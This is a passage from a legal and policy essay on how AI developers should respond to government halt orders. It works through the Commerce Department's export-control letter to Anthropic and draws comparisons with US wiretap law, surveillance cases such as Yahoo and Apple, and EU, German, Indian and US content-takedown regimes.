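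The mismatch did not make the letter void on its face, though, because Lutnick had also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). This provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It isn't limited to military intelligence or to a list of countries, so it might support the letter's breadth, which the regulation cannot. A lawyer with an hour to review the letter could reasonably conclude that both powers were real and that one was broad.

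### Whether using a hosted model is an export

But both powers concern exports and transfers, and it is doubtful whether someone who types a question into Claude has received an export. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

The letter's legal basis is strongest where it applies to Anthropic's foreign employees who can open the model's weights. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An employee who can open the weights has the technology itself. Rozenshtein observes that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

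Even for weights, the government had little existing law to rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), issued in January 2025, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the bureau did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The weights control was therefore still formally in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it, and reviving a rule the administration had condemned as a burden on innovation would have been awkward.

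Ordinary users never receive the model's weights or see its architecture or source code. A deemed export requires a release, and Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. Mayer Brown adds three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and the industry had relied on them for years.

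Congress seems to have read the law the same way. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes this as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate had not acted on it when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the bureau lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about what existing law allows, and a vote in one chamber cannot change what a 2018 statute means.

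Commerce could also argue that the models' outputs count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, and Claude clearly releases its answers to the user. But in his letter, Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone to build. On this theory, Commerce could restrict some answers, but it would struggle to justify stopping foreigners from using Fable for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday.

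### The better argument

Commerce can reply that these distinctions matter little to an adversary. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need the weights if it can get a hosted model to find flaws in American software. It might also copy much of the model's ability by distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of foreign laboratories doing this, as Harvard Law Review notes, so it can't easily dismiss the risk. The worldwide scope is also easier to defend than it looks, because foreign spies can open accounts in other countries, such as Canada. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

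Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds a reason for acting before the evidence is complete, which is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Hoefer also distinguishes controls on any sensitive capability from controls only on capabilities that adversaries cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could do what Fable did, is a good answer under the narrower approach but almost irrelevant under the broader one. Lutnick did not indicate in his letter which approach he was taking, so Anthropic could not know whether its best evidence was relevant.

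The reply to the distillation argument is that the regulations already address a similar case. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, can be turned back into source code with enough effort, yet the rules exclude it from deemed exports. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not amount to a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The fear that spies will use Canadian accounts helps explain why a government would want a worldwide rule, but it does less to show that a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries provides one.

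Another possible argument for Anthropic was that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review calls this plausible, but it fits badly with the claim that users receive no software, because Anthropic widely disseminated only access.

On ordinary users, the case against the order is stronger than the case for it. Commerce departed from its own published position in a private letter that gave no reasons, and it relied partly on a regulation with a much narrower purpose. The government probably has the stronger case on foreign staff with access to the weights. The November 2026 rule did little to settle the matter. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that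 it narrows the bureau's old view of remote access without entirely overturning it.

### Clarity and penalties

Lutnick's letter named the two models and used a defined term for the people it covered. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions that needed a licence, such as taking a model out of the United States or releasing it to a foreign person inside the country.

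Officials had spent the day trying to get the models withdrawn, so Anthropic could hardly claim not to know what they meant. On a very literal reading, it could have argued that answering a prompt does not release the model, and kept the service running on the grounds that it was exporting nothing. Commerce's next letter, on 26 June, confirmed the broader reading, under which the licence requirement covered use. According to Mayer Brown, the letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Exempting organisations that only used the model would have been pointless if the requirement had never covered use. A company that asks for clarification in this situation is really disputing the law, and should do so openly.

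The penalties made it reckless to rely on the literal reading. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not depend on intent and can reach the greater of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If every foreign user's session counted as an export, Anthropic could have committed a huge number of violations overnight. A company will also find it hard to argue that a violation was innocent when it has just read a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

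A developer can find these figures in an hour, but can't determine in that time whether the department would prosecute executives who acted on the bureau's own advisory opinions, and few executives would risk prosecution to find out.

### Whether doubtful law justifies delay

The June letter passed a facial check because it came from the right department, cited real powers, and contained an order engineers could carry out. But its legal basis was doubtful on the point that mattered most to users, and specialists didn't quickly resolve the doubt. Rozenshtein, writing three days later and before the letter was public, found the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing novel and uncertain. Anthropic's lawyers could not have expected to do better on a Friday night, and their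 client badly wanted a particular answer.

There is a reasonable argument for waiting anyway. A wrongful halt harms users immediately, and officials had already spent about 24 hours in talks, so another night might have added little risk. Obeying a doubtful order also makes the next one easier to issue. Hoefer warns that individual enforcement decisions become precedents that gradually begin to work like a rule, without anyone having debated it.

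Almost every early use of a power to halt AI systems will rest on doubtful law, because no court has tested it. If that kind of doubt excused delay, companies could delay nearly every order, including those that stop something dangerous. The developer seldom sees all the government's evidence and has a financial stake in the result. A judge can weigh the same legal doubts without that stake, and can suspend the order if they are serious enough. A service halted wrongly can be restored, but delay may let an adversary copy an ability that nobody can then take back. Uncertainty about how far a real power extends is therefore a reason to go to court quickly, but a poor reason to keep the system running in the meantime.

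A developer can fairly hold off while it asks questions, however, if anyone can see the defect in the document, such as a letter that cites no law, comes from an office with no authority over the matter or names another company's product. Some cases would fall in between, as if Lutnick had cited only the military-intelligence regulation. His demand would then have gone far beyond what that regulation could support, and Anthropic would have had a decent argument for blocking the listed countries immediately and demanding an explanation for the rest of the world. It might well have shut everything down anyway because of the possible criminal penalties.

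Developers can do much of this work before a letter arrives. The advisory opinions, the definition of a release and the House bill were public before June 2026. A company that has worked out which agencies can halt its systems, under which laws, and where that authority is weak can use its hour to examine whatever is new in the letter.

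## The wiretap model: execute valid orders, check the paper

Since 1968, a detailed statute has governed how American phone companies respond to wiretap orders. Like a halt order, a wiretap order makes a private firm act against its own customers, usually at short notice and on evidence the firm never sees. Congress left a judge to decide whether the wiretap is justified and gave the phone company little more to do than check that the order appears valid.

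### From the judge to the switch

Under 18 USC 2518, *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, an investigator who wants to tap a phone must apply to a judge in writing and under oath. The judge can approve the tap only after finding probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime, that the tap will pick up communications about it, and that the line is connected to the crime or the suspect. Ordinary investigative methods must also have failed, or look too dangerous or unlikely to work.

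Under section 2518(4), the judge's order must state the target's name (if known), the line, the type of communication, the offence, the agency and the period. The period cannot exceed thirty days without a renewal. If the investigator asks, the judge also directs the carrier to provide "forthwith" whatever help the tap needs, while disturbing the customer's service as little as possible. The government pays the carrier's reasonable expenses.

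The order then goes to the carrier. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires carriers to build networks that can isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government without anyone else's (47 USC 1002). A tap inside the carrier's switching premises may start only with a court order or other lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own employees (47 USC 1004), so the police cannot turn it on themselves.

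The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has added rules on how carriers handle wiretaps. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each carrier must appoint a senior officer to take responsibility for taps and give the police a contact they can reach at any hour. Staff need both legal authorisation and the carrier's own authorisation before they act. The carrier's authorisation refers only to the company's procedures for supervising its employees, so it isn't a veto. The person in charge signs a record of the line, the starting time, the officer who presented the order and the person who signed it. A carrier that discovers illegal surveillance on its premises must report it to the affected law enforcement agencies. The FCC left the rest to the companies, writing in its 1999 rule on implementing CALEA that it was not its job to "micro-manage" their policies.

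In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, specially designated officials can begin a tap before getting an order. They must apply to a judge within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the tap ends and the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained.

### What the carrier may judge

A carrier does not decide whether the suspect looks guilty or whether the police should have tried something else first. The judge seals the application, so the carrier could hardly assess either question. Section 2518 gives carriers one express ground for asking a judge to change or cancel an order, which is that they cannot help "in a timely or reasonable fashion". This ground concerns feasibility rather than the merits of the investigation, and it applies only to roving taps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another.

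The carrier is expected to read the order, though, as two phone companies learned in *Banks v. Platt et al* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. In 2013 a state judge had authorised police to intercept "wire" communications, meaning voice calls but not text messages. An agent faxed one of the orders to T-Mobile with "Turn on SMS" handwritten on the cover sheet. T-Mobile and Sprint handed over texts, and two men convicted of drug offences partly as a result of the investigation sued them.

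The court refused to rule for the carriers before trial. It held that the orders had not authorised intercepting the texts, and that "following handwritten directives on coversheets" was not the same as relying on a court order. At least two carriers, including Sprint, had refused to intercept texts under similar orders until the judge clarified them, which was particularly awkward for the companies.

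Police officers in the same case won. They were accused of intercepting calls outside the judge's territory, but the court thought people without legal training could reasonably rely on a judge about that and did not have to research case law to correct him. This is close to the old rule in *Abbott v. Yost*, under which an officer was liable for defects visible in the document but not for hidden ones.

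A carrier did better in *Jacobson v. Rose* (1978), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. When a Nevada sheriff's department wanted to tap a casino hotel, Nevada Bell asked for a more precise order before it helped. The department then ran the tap for nine days after the order expired. The court ruled that Nevada Bell could be liable even though none of its staff had listened to a call, but that a jury could find it had acted in good faith. The company could reasonably assume that the officers would obey the order, so it did not have to "police" them. The sheriff and his chief deputy did not have this defence, because they should have read the order and hadn't.

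### Immunity for obedience

Carriers can safely defer to judges because the law protects them when they do. 18 USC 2511(2)(a)(ii), *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), bars lawsuits against a carrier for help it gave "in accordance with the terms" of a court order, a statute or an official certification. Section 2520(d) makes good-faith reliance on a court order a complete defence. The Ninth Circuit read this defence as requiring a belief that was both honest and reasonable.

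Without these protections, a carrier could owe each victim of an unlawful tap $10,000 or more in statutory damages and would have the same reason to resist orders as the early American officers who were personally liable.

The protection is also usefully limited to what the order authorises. A carrier risks lawsuits from its customers if it hands over too much and penalties from the judge if it hands over too little, so it has good reason to do exactly what the order requires.

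### Surveillance without a judge after September 2001

The wiretap statute also lets a carrier help without a court order if the Attorney General, or an official who can approve emergency taps, certifies in writing that the law requires no warrant, that all statutory requirements have been met and that the help is needed. The certification must specify the help and how long it will last, and it gives the carrier the same immunity as a court order would. But checking that the document is valid on its face matters more here, because no judge has reviewed the demand.

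In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without court orders and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 had set up a special court to approve national-security surveillance inside the United States, and the administration bypassed it. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, from The New York Times.

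The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that the companies that helped had received letters at regular intervals, each stating that the President had authorised the activities. All but one also stated that the Attorney General had determined the activities to be lawful. The other letter, which covered less than sixty days, stated that the President's own counsel had made that determination.

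A lawyer checking the statute could have seen within minutes that the President's counsel is not among the officials who can certify that a carrier needs no warrant. The other letters are harder to judge because the committee only summarised them, but stating that something is lawful is not quite the same as stating that no warrant is required and every statutory condition has been met. It is not publicly known whether the carriers' lawyers noticed the change of signatory. The change reflected a real dispute, because the Justice Department's leaders had refused in March 2004 to approve the programme as it stood.

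USA Today reported in May 2006 that Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, had refused to take part when the NSA asked for its customers' call records without a court order. Qwest's lawyers reportedly suggested that the agency go to the special court, or at least get a letter from the Attorney General's office, but it declined to do either. Joseph Nacchio, who ran Qwest until 2002, confirmed through his lawyer that he had refused because there was no warrant or other legal process. If that is right, Qwest did only a facial check of whether the NSA had the necessary paper.

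The story has weak points. USA Today later said it could not confirm that two of the other companies it had named had contracted to supply such records. Nacchio was also facing charges of insider trading, and a jury convicted him in 2007. He claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, but no court has established this.

AT&T customers sued the company in January 2006, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. They relied partly on Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described a secret room in a San Francisco building that received a copy of the internet traffic passing through. That July, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. He held that, if the allegations were true, no company in AT&T's position could reasonably have thought such a dragnet legal. The government's claim of state secrecy made it hard for AT&T to say whether it had a certification.

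Congress passed a law in July 2008 that ended the litigation. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*, a court must dismiss a suit against a company if the Attorney General certifies that one of several conditions is met. One condition covers help given between September 2001 and January 2007 at the written request of the Attorney General or an intelligence chief. The request had to indicate that the President had authorised the activity and that it "had been determined to be lawful". It did not matter who had made that determination, so the letter that relied on the President's counsel qualified. Walker dismissed dozens of cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011.

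The immunity protected carriers even if their paperwork failed the conditions that Congress itself had set. Supporters argued that the companies had acted on assurances from the top of government just after a terrible attack, and that they would hesitate next time if they faced years of lawsuits. That is a decent reason to spare the companies ruinous damages, but Congress could have limited the damages, or made the government pay them, and still let a court decide whether the letters were good enough. A company that had checked carefully and refused, as Qwest reportedly did, gained nothing from its care. If lawmakers excuse defective paperwork afterwards, the facial check becomes a formality in exactly the cases where no judge is involved.

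### Yahoo's challenge

Yahoo resisted a surveillance demand made under the Protect America Act of August 2007. The act let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. A company could challenge a directive before the special surveillance court, and the government could ask the same court to enforce it.

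Yahoo received its directives in November 2007 and refused to comply, arguing that they violated its users' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The court ordered it to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed, and the court refused to stay the order. The government meanwhile asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began complying in May, under threat of contempt, and never paid a fine. It lost its appeal in August.

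Yahoo therefore fits the "delay" row of the table of roles for about six months, and then "comply and contest" once a judge had ruled against it and refused a stay. The government could fairly complain about the delay, since the courts found the surveillance lawful and the government lost whatever it would have collected in the meantime. In Yahoo's defence, nobody else was likely to bring the case, because its users did not know about the directives. The public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved. The appeals court let Yahoo argue on its users' behalf.

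Secrecy is the best argument for letting a company wait for a judge's ruling before it complies. Once the company hands over someone's messages, the disclosure can't be undone, and the person affected may never learn that there was anything to object to.

### Orders to build something

Connecting a tap to a system designed for taps is routine, but sometimes the government wants a company to make or change something first. CALEA is little help to the government here, because it does not authorise agencies to dictate the design of equipment or forbid a feature. Carriers need not decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it. The act also exempts "information services" from the duty to build in a tapping capability, although the FCC concluded in 2005 that the act covers broadband providers and internet phone services that connect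 to the ordinary telephone network.

The government has instead relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders necessary to support their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the FBI was investigating gambling and had a court order to put pen registers, which record dialed numbers, on two phone lines. The company showed agents where the wires were but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices discreetly. Agents searched for four days but could not find a place to run their own wires without alerting the suspects.

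The Supreme Court ruled against the company on this point by five votes to four. The company was closely connected to the case because the suspects were using its lines. It had no substantial interest in refusing, since it used pen registers itself, for example to check bills. The order required little work, the government would pay for it, and the FBI had no other way to carry out the surveillance. But the Court added that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties.

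The FBI tested that limit in 2016. It had the locked iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's protections against guessing the passcode, and gave it five business days to object. Apple was not defying the order when it objected, because the order allowed for objections. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, but it worried more that the software would weaken the security of other iPhones and that prosecutors would keep asking for it. Manhattan's district attorney said at the time that his office alone had 175 locked devices.

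No court settled the San Bernardino dispute. The FBI asked for a postponement the day before the hearing, and a week later it announced that someone else had opened the phone. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had already refused a similar request, partly because Congress had considered such duties in CALEA and had not imposed them. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an FBI unit had known of a contractor who was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution, but that the bureau's teams had coordinated poorly. If Apple had obeyed the order immediately, it would have built a permanent tool for breaking its own security to open a phone that the FBI soon got into without Apple's help.

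British law gives the government more power over design. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government used this power to demand that Apple keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature stores the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the accounts even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain, which avoided building a way around the encryption but left British customers with weaker protection. Apple was not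 allowed to tell them about the notice.

Apple also brought a claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national-security cases. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* explains why that campaign group and three others brought their own complaint in March 2025. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. The tribunal rejected that and later held a hearing in three parts, one of them closed to Apple (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). In August 2025 the US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October newspapers reported that the government had issued a new notice limited to British users.

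On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It found no good evidence that admitting this would harm national security. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, the judges observed that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. Apple may now acknowledge the notice, but after nearly two years the tribunal has not yet considered whether it is lawful. That hearing is likely in the first half of 2027 (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). The notice's contents remain unpublished, and users outside Britain could still turn on the feature in late November 2026.

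### The security cost of built-in access

Apple had good reason to fear that others would misuse a built-in capability, because this had already happened on a phone network. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Ericsson's switching software already contained functions for lawful interception, and the intruders added hidden software that turned them on. Vodafone had not bought the companion system that carriers use to manage and record lawful taps, so no log showed a mismatch between the taps running and the taps ordered.

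Ericsson found the hidden software in March 2005 while investigating undelivered text messages. Vodafone quickly removed it, which destroyed the best chance of tracing whoever was listening. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal revealed a much larger intrusion into American carriers by Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information covered by American court orders. A foreign intelligence service may be able to learn from that information which of its agents the United States is watching.

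CALEA requires an employee to activate each tap. This is meant to prevent secret use, but it does little against someone who has taken over the equipment. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted the same provision as requiring carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. A new FCC majority withdrew that interpretation in November 2025.

An attacker could likewise gain control of a mechanism for halting an AI model, including the shutdown capabilities that some AI bills would require. Users would notice a false halt much sooner than anyone noticed the Athens taps, but it could interrupt every business that depends on the model at once. This risk is a strong argument against giving a government its own remote switch. If someone at the developer has to confirm each order and carry it out, a stolen government password is not enough to stop the system.

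### What an AI halt can borrow from wiretap law

The office procedures are the easiest part to copy. A developer can name a senior person who answers for halts, give agencies a contact they can reach outside office hours, and have whoever carries out an order sign a record of the sender and the steps taken. Agencies would have to specify the system, the users and the period in each order. The thirty-day limit would be particularly valuable because the government would have to justify renewing an order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied until further notice, so the company had to persuade the government to lift the restriction.

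Immunity should carry over too, but the wiretap wording may be too narrow. Protection for help given "in accordance with the terms" of an order would have covered Anthropic for cutting off foreign users in June 2026, but perhaps not for cutting off Americans at home, whom the letter did not cover. A carrier can isolate one phone line because CALEA requires it to have that ability, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that evening. A halt law would need to protect a developer that stops more than the order requires because it has no faster way to comply. That protection would need to end once the developer could have restored access for users the order did not cover.

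Judicial review is harder to copy. Carriers can carry out a wiretap order without judging its merits because a court has already considered them, but no court had considered the Commerce Department's letter. In that respect, it was closer to the letters that carriers received after 2001. One compromise, based on the emergency wiretap rule, would be for an urgent halt to take effect at once but lapse unless the agency applies to a judge within 48 hours. Judges have far more practice assessing probable cause than assessing what a model can do, so they would probably need independent technical advice.

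A wiretap is secret and aimed at one person, while a halt is visible and affects every user it covers. That visibility weakens the case for letting a developer hold out as Yahoo did, because the developer is not the only one who can defend the users. They know within minutes that something has happened, and they can complain, switch to a competitor or sue, as one of Anthropic's customers did. A halt is also easier to reverse than a tap, although a business that lost a week's work will not get it back.

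A halt, however, is broader than a wiretap. Congress designed wiretap orders to affect as few people and disturb even the suspect's service as little as possible. A halt is meant to interrupt service, like an order to shut down a phone network. A judge's finding about one suspect cannot justify that, so an agency should have to explain why a narrower measure would not work, much as the police have to explain why they need a wiretap.

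The Supreme Court also said that New York Telephone had no substantial interest in refusing. Carriers lose almost nothing from a tap, and the government covers their costs. A developer may lose its best product, so it has a much stronger claim to a hearing than a carrier does.

The Apple cases are a better guide than the ordinary wiretap for orders to modify a model. Taking a model offline is like connecting a tap, because the developer already has the controls and can comply immediately, then challenge the order afterward. Retraining the model or building a new form of access for the government takes weeks and may create a weakness that outlasts the dispute. A developer should be able to raise those objections in court before it starts the work, as Apple did in 2016. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the government can ask for the model to be suspended in the meantime.

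## The takedown model: how much firms judge when told to remove content

Websites and search engines often have to decide whether a post, picture or link is unlawful before they remove it, whereas a phone company almost never decides whether a wiretap is justified. Researchers have also studied how often removal demands are wrong, and comparable evidence is mostly lacking for wiretap law.

Many removal demands come from private people, and no official has reviewed the claim when the firm receives it. The law often leaves the firm to judge the claim by default. If a court or agency has already found the content illegal, the firm has much less to decide, and its position is closer to that of a developer ordered to halt a system. The table starts with the regimes that leave the firm the most to decide.

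| Regime | Who demands removal | What the firm judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Google Spain* (EU) | The person named in the search results | Whether privacy outweighs the public's interest in the link |
| NetzDG (Germany, until 2024) | Any user | Whether the post breaks criminal law |
| Section 512 (US copyright) | The copyright owner | Whether to remove the material or risk a lawsuit |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | The person in an intimate image | Whether the request is valid |
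| *Shreya Singhal* (India) | A court or the government | Whether the demand comes from a proper authority |
| Digital Services Act, Article 9 (EU) | A national court or agency | Whether the order is complete |
| Regulation 2021/784 (EU) | A national authority | Whether the order has obvious errors or gaps |

### Firms that decide for themselves

Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, objected that a Google search for his name still produced an old newspaper notice about a debt he had long since settled. In *Google Spain SL v. Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a search engine must remove some links from the results for a person's name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The person asks the search engine first and can go to the authorities if it refuses. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, privacy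 normally overrides both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, unless the public has a stronger claim, for example because of the person's role in public life.

Google therefore has to decide whether a surgeon's old malpractice case still matters to patients. Perez calls this a delegation of judgment and considers it a necessary trade-off for being able to limit access to many websites through one company. Google uses this discretion. Its researchers reported in 2019 that it had removed a little under half of the more than three million links people had asked it to remove. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the same court made the task easier when someone says a page is false. That person must supply the evidence, and the search engine need not investigate the facts itself.

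American copyright law also leaves the decision to the firm, but makes removal much safer. Under 17 USC 512, a site that hosts users' uploads owes no damages for their copyright infringement if it promptly removes the material after a proper notice from the owner. The section doesn't require removal, so a site that thinks the notice is wrong can leave the material up, but it then gives up this protection and could owe up to $150,000 per work if a court finds that it infringed wilfully. Karaganis and Urban write that services decide according to their own review and "their tolerance for risk". The section also protects the site from claims by the user whose material it removes, as long as it passes on the complaint and restores the material if the user objects and the owner doesn't sue. Restoration takes at least ten business days.

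Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million, but there was no penalty for removing lawful posts. The act took full effect in 2018, and the EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024.

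The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The person in the image can demand removal without going to court. The platform then has 48 hours to take down the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Missing the deadline can cost $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable for doing so, and the act gives the uploader no procedure for having the image restored.

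Section 512, the NetzDG and the TAKE IT DOWN Act all encourage firms to remove content when they are unsure, much as the export penalties encouraged Anthropic to cut off too many users.

### How often the demands are wrong

The best-known study of copyright notices suggests that a firm that grants every request will remove much that it shouldn't. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests from the 108 million sent to Google Search over six months in 2013. In about 4 per cent, the page plainly did not match the work it allegedly infringed, which would amount to some 4.5 million requests overall. Another 28 per cent raised other doubts, such as a possible fair-use defence or a badly formatted notice.

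The researchers also sampled requests to Google Image Search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses. About 70 per cent of those were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, but the share was still over a third without that person's requests. Automated senders tended to misidentify the work, while small senders more often had a weak claim. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that people made more mistakes on average, but that automation had made "meaningful human review difficult or impossible" because of the volume.

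The study measured senders' mistakes, not Google's, and Google rejects some requests. A questionable notice can also concern a page that does infringe. Even so, a firm that checks nothing will act on every mistaken notice it receives.

The German evidence is harder to interpret. For the first half of 2018, YouTube reported removing about 27 per cent of the items that people complained about under the NetzDG, Facebook 21 per cent and Twitter 11 per cent. The companies were not deleting everything to escape a fine, but we can't tell from the figures whether the posts they deleted were illegal.

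In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, collected comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and had legal experts assess them. About 99 per cent of the German comments were lawful, but so were about 95 per cent of those in Sweden, which had no law like Germany's NetzDG. The researchers could not tell who had deleted a comment or why, and page owners and the platforms' own rules probably account for most of the deletions in both countries. Nobody seems to have measured how much lawful speech disappeared because of the NetzDG's fines.

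The research may also be lopsided. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of studies of over-removal, notes that many of them come from academics and advocates with a particular interest in free expression. It would like more data on the opposite error, in which a firm ignores a valid demand. The studies are therefore good evidence that over-removal happens, but not that it is more common than the opposite error.

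The first results of the TAKE IT DOWN Act concern missing procedures rather than mistaken removals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the 48-hour removal duty on 19 May 2026. A day later it announced it had written to a dozen major tech firms that gave victims no way to request removal, according to The Record's *FTC warns 12 major tech firms of violating Take It Down Act*. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to report a platform that had not acted after 48 hours.

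Those reports will help the FTC find images that platforms failed to remove, but they are unlikely to reveal lawful photographs that platforms took down. Civil-society groups had warned Congress about the bill while it was being negotiated. On the day of the deadline, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to cover the act in their transparency reports, which would help show whether people are abusing it.

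### Letting the state decide

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court relieved firms of much of the need to judge whether posts are unlawful. Under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, a platform loses its immunity for users' posts if it leaves a post up after gaining "actual knowledge" that it is unlawful or being told so by the government. The Court read "actual knowledge" as knowledge of a court order. It thought companies such as Google and Facebook would struggle to judge which of millions of requests were legitimate.

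That reason does not apply to AI. No developer will receive millions of halt orders, so its senior lawyers could read every one. It is more likely to lack time and access to the government's evidence. The ruling also doesn't guarantee that a judge will decide instead of the firm, because a notification from a government agency is enough.

In the EU, Article 9 of the Digital Services Act lists what an order to remove illegal content must contain. The issuing court or agency must identify itself, cite its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and give enough information to find it, such as an exact web address. It must also tell the firm and the user how they can challenge the order, and limit the order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary. The firm must report back whether and when it acted, and must inform the user. The power to order removal and any deadline for it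 come from other laws.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have failed this test because he gave no reasons. If he had given them, Anthropic could have responded to the government's evidence instead of guessing what it was.

### One hour to remove terrorist content

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) provides the closest equivalent in content law to an urgent halt order. A national authority can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or disable access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. Albus, in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, describes the regulation as the first EU instrument with binding rules on how hosts moderate illegal content. A host that systematically or persistently misses the deadline can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

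The authority must do a fair amount of work before the hour starts. If it has never sent that host an order, it must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending one, except in an emergency. It must then fill in a standard form, such as the one in the Malta Police Force's *Removal Order* (2026), which opens with the one-hour deadline. On the form, the authority must cite the regulation, give the exact web address, explain in enough detail why the content counts as terrorist, and set out how the host and the user can appeal. It adds a time stamp and an electronic signature, then sends the form to the host's designated contact point by a method that lets the host confirm the sender.

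A host can delay removal only if it cannot comply, perhaps because of a technical failure that isn't its fault, or if the order contains "manifest errors" or too little information to carry out. It must tell the authority without undue delay, asking for clarification if the order is the problem. The hour it has to comply starts only once the obstacle has gone or the clarification has arrived.

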